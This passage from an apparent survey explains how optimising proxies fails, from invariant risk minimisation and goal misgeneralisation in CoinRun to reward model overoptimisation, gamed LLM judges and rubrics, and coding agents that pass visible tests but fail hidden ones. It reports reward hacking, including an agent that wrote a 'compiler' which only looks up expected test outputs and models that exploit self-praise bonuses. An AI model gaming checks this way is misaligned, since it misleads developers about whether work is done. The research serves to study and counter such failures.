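*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a developer trains a network to tell cows from camels in images. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network can reach a low training error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then misclassifies a cow on a sandy beach.

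### Learning what stays the same

Training data often come from several sources, called environments or domains, which developers normally shuffle together. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed using the information about which source each example came from. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, but 90% in another. The link between cows and grass then varies between the countries, while the link between cows and their shape does not.

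This suggests an intermediate property called invariance. A predictor should rest on features whose relation to the right answer is the same in every training environment, in the hope that the relation will also hold in new ones. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns this into a training objective:

minimise over Φ and w: the sum over e of Rₑ(w∘Φ)

subject to: w is the best classifier on top of Φ in every training environment e

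Here Φ is the part of the model that turns an input into features, w is the classifier that turns the features into an answer, and Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. If Φ keeps the background, the best w differs between the two countries, so no single w meets the condition. One w can be the best in both countries if Φ keeps only the animal's shape.

This objective is hard to minimise because checking the condition means solving a separate training problem for each environment. The practical version therefore replaces the condition with a penalty:

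minimise over Φ: the sum over e of [Rₑ(Φ) + λ·(slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²]

Φ now produces the prediction itself, and w is a single number that multiplies every prediction. If scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would lower the loss in some environment, the slope of that loss with respect to w is not zero, and the training objective adds a penalty. The coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty.

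Arjovsky and colleagues ran an experiment on images of handwritten digits. The label was 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but they flipped a random quarter of the labels, so the digit's shape matched the label only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

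A small calculation shows how the penalty works. Let the labels be −1 and +1, and let the loss be half the squared error. The best prediction from colour alone, over both training environments, is 0.7 or −0.7. This is too strong in the first environment, where 0.6 would be best, and too weak in the second, where 0.8 would be. The losses add up to 0.51 and the squared slopes to 0.0098. The best prediction from shape alone is 0.5 or −0.5 in both environments, so the slopes are zero, and the losses add up to 0.75. The sum of the losses and λ times the squared slopes is therefore lower for colour when λ is below about 24.5, and lower for shape when λ is above that.

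The table gives the accuracies that Arjovsky and colleagues measured, along with the best possible result for a model that ignores colour.

| Training method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

IRM gave up accuracy on the training data and did far better on the test data. However, Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings using the test environment, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* This gave IRM a large advantage that a developer facing a real distribution shift would not have, since no test environment would be available.

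### Predictors that only look invariant

Invariance across the training environments is a proxy for invariance across all the environments where the model will be used. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies when invariance in training leads to this broader invariance. In the paper's model of the data, some features have a fixed relation to the label, while others, called environmental features, have a relation that changes between environments.

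"The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization" proves that if the features combine linearly, invariant risk minimization (IRM) finds the right predictor only when there are more training environments than environmental features. With fewer, several unstable features can combine into one that looks stable. Suppose two environmental features have averages of 1 and 2 for positive examples in one environment, and 2 and 1 in another, with the signs reversed for negative examples and the same amount of noise throughout. Each feature changes between environments, but their sum averages 3 for positive examples in both. The sum therefore passes the invariance test, and using it lowers the training loss. In a new environment where both averages for positive examples are negative, the sum favors the wrong label. Adding a third training environment with averages of 1 and 1 would make the sum fail the test,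 but photographs may have thousands of environmental features, and developers seldom have that many training environments.

With non-linear models, a low penalty doesn't guarantee invariance on data far from the training set, even with many training environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that uses only stable features on inputs close to the training data and all features elsewhere. With 100 environmental features, this predictor can differ from the ideal one on fewer than four in a million training examples, so its penalty is tiny. But on test data far enough from the training data, it behaves almost exactly like a model from ordinary training, and it can be wrong nearly every time if the unstable correlations reverse there. The construction doesn't show that training would actually find such a predictor.

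Kamath and colleagues found a failure that does not require an unusual predictor. They reduced the coloured digits to two yes-or-no features, shape and colour. Shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. Colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. The table shows the average loss (half the squared error) of the best predictor under each objective.

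| Objective | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM with the full condition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the practical penalty, made as strict as possible | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The practical version does worse than ordinary training because it relies on colour even more. Its penalty tests only whether multiplying all the predictions by the same number would help. In both training environments, the predictions are slightly too strong when shape and colour agree and too weak when they disagree. These errors cancel, so the slope of the loss with respect to the multiplier is zero and the predictor meets the penalty's test for invariance. Adding any number of training environments in which colour matches the label more than 72% of the time doesn't change the result.

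All three predictors still give the same yes-or-no answers in this example, so they differ only in confidence. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a matching set of coloured digits, IRM did about as well as ordinary training, which was better than the theory predicted for IRM. On the original coloured digits, IRM had a clearly lower test loss than ordinary training over a range of random settings. But the settings that looked best on the training environments produced a network that did worse than always predicting zero.

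Requiring exact invariance does not solve the problem, because any finite sample has small chance differences between environments. Kamath and colleagues imitated these differences by changing the proportions in three training environments by at most half a percentage point. The strict version of the penalty then ruled out every predictor except the one that always predicts zero.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

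By 2020, researchers had proposed dozens of methods for learning from several domains, but had tested them on different data, with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a common test, DomainBed, with seven image datasets. One contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and another contains pictures of wild animals from cameras in different places. They hid one domain at a time, trained on the others, and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They compared nine methods and trained 45,900 networks.

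Ordinary training on the pooled data reached an average accuracy of 67.0%, compared with 66.0% for IRM and 67.2% for the best method. On four standard datasets, ordinary training also beat the best previously published results, probably because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used a larger network, more data augmentation and careful tuning. They note that these changes might also improve other methods.

How they chose the settings, such as the strength of a penalty, made a large difference on the coloured digits.

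| Data used to choose the settings | Coloured digits, ordinary | Coloured digits, IRM | All datasets, ordinary | All datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training domain held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Images from the test domain | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM had a clear advantage on the coloured digits only when the settings were chosen using images from the test domain. Held-out images from the training domains have the same misleading colours as the training images, so choosing settings by accuracy on them favours networks that use colour. The penalty can steer a network away from colour, but the right strength for it cannot be determined from the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore regard a method as incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings.

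DomainBed's comparison is a weaker test of invariance than it seems. In the other six datasets, the images look different from one domain to another but still show the same kinds of things, such as dogs. Ordinary training is therefore likely to suffer less on them than on the coloured digits, where the most useful feature in training becomes harmful in testing. DomainBed shows that invariance penalties help little on common image benchmarks, but not how much they could help where correlations reverse and developers have a good way to choose the settings.

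Later evaluations have mostly confirmed that ordinary training is hard to beat. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) lists several, including one from 2025 in which ERM++, a better-tuned version of ordinary training, outperformed all recent specialised methods on DomainBed. Training for flatness has not been a reliable substitute. *DGSAM* (2025) includes a comparison on the wildlife pictures in which SAM reached 43.3%, against 46.1% for ordinary training and 47.6% for IRM. Researchers still use DomainBed's rules to test new methods, as in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026).

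In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (May 2026), Dong, Li and colleagues extended the comparison to models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 tasks and compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods. The table gives average accuracies for three kinds of task. The last column is for models trained directly on the target domain, as an estimate of the accuracy that is possible.

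| Task | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | Trained on the target domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising kitchen activities from video and sound | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Diagnosing faults in motors | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Judging sentiment | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, which fits the sentiment task but not the motor faults. The table makes the specialised methods look better than they are, because it lists the best one for each task, chosen after the results were known. The winner on the kitchen videos came last on the motor faults, behind ordinary training. A developer who had to choose a method in advance could not count on the gains in the middle column. Even the best method on the motor faults scored more than 20 points below a model trained on the right data.

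### Perfectly matched features, completely wrong answers

Other methods train a model to produce similar features in every domain. A developer may have labelled data from one domain (the source) but only unlabelled data from the domain where the model will be used (the target). The developer then trains the model to classify the source data correctly and to produce features with the same distribution in both domains. The developer can measure success at both without target labels.

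Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, gave a simple example in which a model achieves both aims perfectly and gets every target case wrong. Each input is a single number x. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 0 up to −0.5 and 1 above it. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1.5 and 0 from 1.5 up. A rule that answers 1 if x is between −0.5 and 1.5, and 0 otherwise, is right in both domains.

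Suppose the model learns the feature z = x + 1 for source inputs and z = x − 1 for target inputs. In both domains z is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two distributions match exactly. The table shows four inputs.

| Domain | Input x | Feature z | Correct label | Answer of the rule "1 if z is above 0.5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Source | −0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Target | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
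| Target | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

The rule classifies every source input correctly and every target input incorrectly. No other rule based on z can fix this, because a source input and a target input with the same z always have opposite labels. Every answer is therefore wrong in exactly one domain, so the two error rates always add up to 100%, and lowering the source error raises the target error by the same amount.

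The model satisfies the proxy but not the goal it stands for, and the available data don't show this. If the model had learned z = 2 − x for target inputs instead, the features would match just as perfectly and the source error would still be zero, but every target answer would be right. Because the two models score identically on everything the developer can measure, only target labels could distinguish them, and one label would be enough.

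The example may seem to contradict a well-known theorem behind these methods. Leaving out a term for the finite sample, it states that

target error ≤ source error + distance between the feature distributions + λ*

where λ* is the lowest total error that any one classifier can achieve on the two domains together. Training reduces the first two terms. On the original inputs, λ* was zero, but on the learned features it is 1, so the theorem guarantees only that the target error is at most 100%. Training for the measurable terms had raised the one that nobody could measure.

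Matching can also do harm when a class is more common in one domain than in the other. Suppose that half of the source pictures show cats, but 90% of the target pictures do. If the features match perfectly, any classifier that uses them must answer "cat" equally often in both domains, so its error rates in the two domains add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues proved a general version of this limit. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) also concludes that matching is not enough without assumptions about things nobody can observe.

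Feature matching can still be useful despite these results. CORAL, which matches the means and covariances of features across the training domains, had the highest average in DomainBed, although it beat ordinary training by only 0.2 points. Matching helps if the domains differ mainly in ways that do not affect the answer, such as lighting. Developers need an independent reason to believe that the domains differ in this way, because even a perfect match is not evidence of it.

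### The agent that ran past the coin

A reinforcement learning agent can learn to pursue a misleading feature as its goal. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) ran what they describe as the first explicit experiments on goal misgeneralisation. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only reward, and in training it was always at the far right.

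Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 different computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, then placed the coin at random, always within reach. The agent still handled enemies and obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, sometimes hitting the coin by accident. The reward had been correct throughout, but in training the agent had always earned the same reward for reaching the right-hand end as for getting the coin.

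They then trained more agents, placing the coin randomly in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of training levels. The more levels had a randomly placed coin, the less often the agents ran past the coin in the test. According to a later paper, 2% was enough to prevent the failure.

Other experiments varied the kind of stand-in goal. An agent trained in mazes with cheese always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent, trained to find a yellow gem, almost always went to a yellow star when it had to choose between the star and a red gem. Neither the star nor the red gem was plainly the wrong choice, since the training reward did not settle whether colour or shape mattered.

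In a third maze, an agent used keys to open chests and earned a reward only for opening chests. Chests were twice as common as keys in training, so collecting every key helped the agent earn more reward. When keys were twice as common as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. It behaved as if collecting keys were the goal rather than a means to the reward.

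Koch and colleagues give three conditions for such a failure:

- The training environment is varied enough for the agent to learn skills that still work in new situations.
- Some other goal roughly tracks the true reward during training.
- The two goals come apart in the new situation.

The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because an agent that meets them may still learn the right goal. Koch and colleagues expect an agent to be more likely to learn a wrong goal if that goal is simpler than the true one, gives more frequent feedback, or is much easier to predict from what the agent observes. Running right has most of these advantages over finding a coin. They also suggest that larger models may fail less often where the true reward is hard to predict, because such models can represent it better.

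Like Shah and colleagues, they use "goal" only to describe behaviour, without assuming that the agent represents the end of the level as something to reach.

### Training on the worst case

The CoinRun results suggest including more training levels that separate the true goal from the stand-in. But developers may not know what the stand-in is, and such levels, like the hazards in the driving example, may be so rare that they hardly affect the average. An average can also hide common failures. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) compares a model with a 30% error rate in every domain to one with no errors in half the domains and a 50% error rate in the rest. Ordinary training selects the second because its average error rate is only 25%, even though, if there are two possible answers, it does no better than a coin flip in half the domains.

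In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents to do well in the worst case instead of on average. They measured an agent's regret in a level, which is the best expected reward that any agent could earn there minus what this agent earns. An adversary looked for levels where regret was high, and the agent trained on those.

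Suppose a mouse gets 1 point for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 99.9% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.999 points, within 0.001 of the best possible score. Training that stops this close to the optimum may well produce such a mouse. But an adversary could choose a level with the cheese somewhere else, where the mouse gets nothing and its regret is 1. A mouse whose worst-case regret is close to zero has to go to the cheese wherever it is.

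Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved both parts of this argument in general form. If levels that separate the two goals are rare enough, an agent can be nearly optimal on average and still pursue the wrong goal in every level. But an agent whose worst-case regret is within a small amount ε of the minimum earns within ε of the best possible reward under any mix of levels the adversary can choose. The second result assumes that the agent can observe which level it is in and that the adversary finds the worst case. The guarantee is weaker if the agent observes less or the adversary is less effective.

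The adversary looks for mazes with high regret rather than low reward because walls make the cheese unreachable in some mazes. If it looked for low reward, it could keep choosing these mazes, even though no agent could do better in them and there is nothing to learn. Their regret is zero, so selecting for high regret excludes them.

The experiments used three maze games based on those of Koch and colleagues. In one, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. The third had keys and chests. Ordinary training sampled levels at random. One regret-based method, PLR, stored levels with high estimated regret and trained the agent on them repeatedly. Another, ACCEL, also made small random changes to stored levels to find new ones.

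With ordinary training, agents learned the right goal in the corner and key games only when at least about 10% of the levels separated the two goals. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. All the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner game at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. ACCEL, when given the exact value of the best possible reward, did well in all three games at every share tested above zero, down to one level in 100,000.

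Real developers would rarely have this knowledge. The more realistic versions estimated regret as the highest reward the agent had ever earned in a level minus its current average. This estimate can miss the levels that matter most. If an agent has never opened more than one of three chests in a level and still opens one, its estimated regret is zero, even though it could open all three. In the key game, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training. Editing levels seems to have made the problem worse by letting the adversary go further in the wrong direction.

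The methods also failed when separating levels were too rare for the adversary to find. PLR can only reuse levels that random sampling has already produced, and in the main experiments ACCEL's edits never turned an ordinary level into a separating one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed edits that could make this change, ACCEL could prevent the failure even if none of the original levels were separating. They expect more capable AI systems to make better adversaries, which would help the method keep working as agents become more capable.

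Minimax regret therefore depends on being able to create situations in which the intended goal and the proxy goal lead to different behaviour, and on having the right reward in those situations. That reward is easy to provide in a maze, where a program can check whether the mouse has reached the cheese. If the reward is itself a proxy, it may be least accurate in the unusual situations that an adversary seeks out, and training would then push the agent towards behaviour that the reward wrongly favours.

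## Experiments with reward models whose errors can be measured

For most of what people ask of a language model, no program can check the result as one could in the maze games. Developers rely on a reward model instead, and can find its mistakes only by paying people to judge more answers. To study these mistakes cheaply, researchers replace the people with a second, better model.

### From comparisons to a reward

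A reward model is usually a language model that developers have altered to output a single number, the score. For each prompt, a person sees two answers, A and B, and picks one. Training then fits the scores to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

probability that the person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the person's choice. If A scores 3 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a probability of 88%. The loss is then 0.13 if the person chose A and 2.13 if the person chose B. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it.

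Developers can use the finished reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the unchanged language model writes n answers to each prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. KL divergence also measures how far best-of-n sampling shifts the distribution of answers from the starting model's. With n = 10, the highest-scoring answers become ten times as likely, and an answer with a median score becomes about fifty times less likely. The KL divergence summarizes these changes across all answers and equals ln n − (n − 1)/n.

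### A gold model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised GPT-3 language models against the smaller models' scores. During optimisation, they recorded both the smaller model's score (the proxy) and the gold score.

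The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, a pattern they call overoptimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the gold score, measured as the gain over the starting model:

best-of-n sampling: gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·ln d)

Here a describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and b describes how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

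The table shows the best-of-n formula with a = 1 and b = 0.25, which are invented values.

| Answers per prompt (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first ten answers. The gain peaks at about 147 answers, and at 24 million the chosen answer is no better than a random one. In general, the gain from choosing among answers peaks at a distance of d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

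Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked similar, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

Independent, normally distributed errors cannot explain the decline, since they would only slow the gain. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. Optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in that data.

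Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure. Adding a correction for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

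### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger reward models did better in Gao and colleagues' experiments, mainly because b fell smoothly as size increased. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes of language model. The larger one gained less from optimisation, since it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

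Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, after repeating the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew extremely slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, even when added noise flipped a third of the labels.

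They also proved an upper limit in a simplified model where the gold scores of answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ·√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2m))

K is the KL divergence and m is roughly the number of comparisons relevant to a prompt. With 3,000 relevant comparisons, the limit stops rising at a KL divergence of 8.7, where it is 4.2σ. Ten times as many comparisons raise it to only 4.7σ. Developers should therefore allow more KL divergence when they have more data, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The theorem explains why the gain levels off but not why it falls, because its best case assumes a proxy that makes ideal use of the comparisons, and optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the expected gold score.

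### Whether reward models learn the intended property

The gold experiments used similar prompts in training and testing. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) studied how reward models behave on other kinds of prompt in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, using 69 distribution shifts they built. For each shift, they trained a reward model on one kind of data to choose the response that better follows an instruction, then tested it on another kind.

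A reward model based on the language model LLaMA-30B, trained only on Python programming tasks, chose the right answer to 84% of questions about US history. The model could have reached this high accuracy without learning to judge whether a response follows the instruction, because good responses also tend to be helpful, accurate and typical of internet text.

Clymer and colleagues therefore wrote tests that separate these properties. In a simplified example, the instruction asks for the name of an animal that barks, written without capital letters, and mentions that anyone who does use capitals would receive $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often scored the disobedient response higher. They also gave higher scores to accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and to common human misconceptions. Clymer and colleagues suggest that the models had learned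 to recognise a persona common in internet text rather than obedience to the instruction.

One comparison supports this. On average across all the shifts, the reward model agreed with the correct answer 66% of the time and with a much cruder rule 70% of the time. The rule picks whichever response the language model finds more probable before any fine-tuning. However, the reward model didn't follow the rule more closely when the rule had worked better on the training data, so it had probably not simply learned the rule as a shortcut.

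Larger models did better on data that were very different from the training data, but on average they did no better on tests designed to show whether a model had learned the wrong lesson. The 15 hardest shifts from training to test data make up the GENIES benchmark. On a scale where the model without fine-tuning scores 0 and the best achievable result is about 48, standard fine-tuning scored 4. The best method, which looks for a direction in the model's internal activity that separates good responses from bad ones, scored 12, and it was still close to chance or worse on 6 of the 15 shifts. When training and test data were of the same kind, however, standard fine-tuning was more accurate, at 94% against 86%, so a developer who chose between the two methods on such data would have picked the one that generalised worse.

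These models are old, but shortcuts remain a concern. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, say that reward models often exploit features such as length and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). *UNMASK* (2026) found that length and formatting help to separate preferred from rejected answers in parts of RewardBench 2, a common test of reward models. A reward model could therefore use these features as a shortcut there, but the finding doesn't show that any particular model does. In *RM-Distiller* (2026), a standard reward model relied on superficial patterns in a test of such biases, while one trained with richer guidance from a stronger language model was much more robust.

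### Ensembles, early stopping and penalties

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses the average or, more cautiously, the lowest score. Suppose three reward models each score an honest answer 6, and score an answer that exploits a flaw in two of them 9, 9 and 3. Averaging ranks the exploit higher, 7 to 6, but using the lowest score ranks the honest answer higher, 6 to 3. If all three models share the flaw, the exploit gets 9 from each and no way of combining the scores helps. This is consistent with experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, whose 2023 study, cited by Aouad and colleagues, concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

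Another remedy is to stop training before the gold score falls. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The gold score depended only on how far the language model had moved from its starting point, not on the strength of the penalty, so a penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the same curve. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Either way, developers need an independent measure of quality to know where it peaks.

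They could also collect new comparisons during training and retrain the reward model on them. If a and b stay the same in each round and the distances from all rounds sum to d, the reinforcement learning formula predicts that k rounds raise the final gold score by b·d·ln k. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

A different kind of penalty may help more. *Correlated Proxies* compares penalties on how far a trained policy's behaviour moves from a base policy, and recommends two changes to the usual penalty. The first is to compare how often the two policies end up in each situation, not just which actions they choose there. Two drivers can steer almost identically at every moment, yet one can stay on the road while the other gradually drifts off it.

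The second change is to replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence. For a base distribution Q and a new distribution P, this is the sum of P(x)²/Q(x) over all outcomes x, minus 1. It penalises making rare outcomes common much more heavily than KL divergence does. In the earlier example of heavy-tailed rewards, making extreme outputs far more common gives a KL divergence of only 0.02 but a chi-squared divergence of about a million.

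This penalty comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under that policy. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)) / r

If r is 0.8 and the divergence is 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but a proxy gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any true gain. Developers can estimate r by measuring the true reward only on ordinary behaviour, which is far easier than measuring it on whatever behaviour optimisation might produce.

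*Correlated Proxies* tested the penalties in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in training a language model. In all four, penalising changes in the situations reached gave a better true reward than penalising changes in actions alone. The chi-squared version often beat the KL version and was less sensitive to the strength of the penalty. But it is harder to use, because an additional network has to estimate the divergence during training.

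### Language models as judges

Developers now often use a language model as the judge, sometimes with a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the gold design with judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, trained on scores from the larger model gpt-oss-120b. Most of the language models trained with judges that scored without reasoning first eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores rose and then collapsed, as in the earlier experiments. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the collapse, but neither they, a KL penalty, nor rubrics written by the gold model prevented it.

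In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with rubrics. They trained models on medical and science questions with a cheap judge. Their gold standard was a judge that cost twenty times as much. On a medical benchmark, the gold score of their 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the cheap judge's score kept rising, to 72%. Constant leniency in the cheap judge could explain a gap between the scores, but not why one fell while the other rose.

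As a remedy, they leave out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no trick is rewarded every time. The table gives the same model's gold scores in percent.

| Criteria left out | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

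Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. Ending the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a better model than training with dropout to step 600, but finding the peak would have required the expensive judge.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated errors in applying a rubric from gaps in the rubric itself. To measure the first, they calculated the share of criteria for which a model had newly earned credit that a panel of three stronger judges unanimously rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. The weak judge often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion or merely implied something it should have stated.

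A better judge did not make up for what the rubric left out. After training with the strong judge on medical questions, the panel of three judges preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78% when it compared answers without the rubric. The trained model's answers had become more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. This closely resembles the theoretical model in which optimisation sacrifices whatever the proxy leaves out. However, the evidence is correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with rebalanced rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) takes a related approach, repairing faults in rubrics before training starts.

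Mahmoud and colleagues also found a low-compute signal for when to stop training. They asked the model to write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers became without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without seeing it. In all four main runs, the signal reached its best value within 100 training steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the weak judges' scores did not show that quality had peaked.

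In these studies the judge's flaws are unknown and mixed together. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added known flaws in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. The exploitation tended to start earlier when the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones, probably because training for quality then also made the feature more frequent. In the other two settings, the feature may have been too rare for the model to discover in time. On a health benchmark, training without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise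 lowered it to 36.1.

### Visible and hidden unit tests

For code, hidden tests can serve as the gold model. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests of individual features as often as they liked. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. For a database, a visible test might check sorting or grouping alone, while a hidden test might check a query that uses both.

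The agents optimised against these tests in use, by revising their code to pass, and not during training. They passed nearly all the visible tests, but the share of hidden tests they passed varied widely. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size was only a rough predictor. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but more rounds of revision did not reliably close them. In one extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only looked up the expected outputs of the visible tests.

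Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad, because an agent can honestly try to build a database and fail to make its parts work together. *Countdown-Code* (2026) makes the same distinction and counts a solution as hacking only if it copies values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers designed to pass them. Hidden tests are also not always the best way to detect deliberate cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a language model reading the code was highly effective at spotting clear cases and that hidden tests added very little. Whatever its cause, the gap still matters to a developer who only wants working software.

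### The gold model is also a proxy

A gold model shows how far optimisation has moved a system away from the gold model's scores. Gao and colleagues note that it can't reveal a mismatch between those scores and what people want, for example when human labellers choose answers that only appear good. They also warn that the proxy and gold models may make related mistakes, and note that language models in 2022 were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

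Liu and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained judges to reason before scoring. By the usual standard, these judges solved the problem, because the gold scores of models trained with them kept rising instead of showing the usual collapse, and rose sharply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

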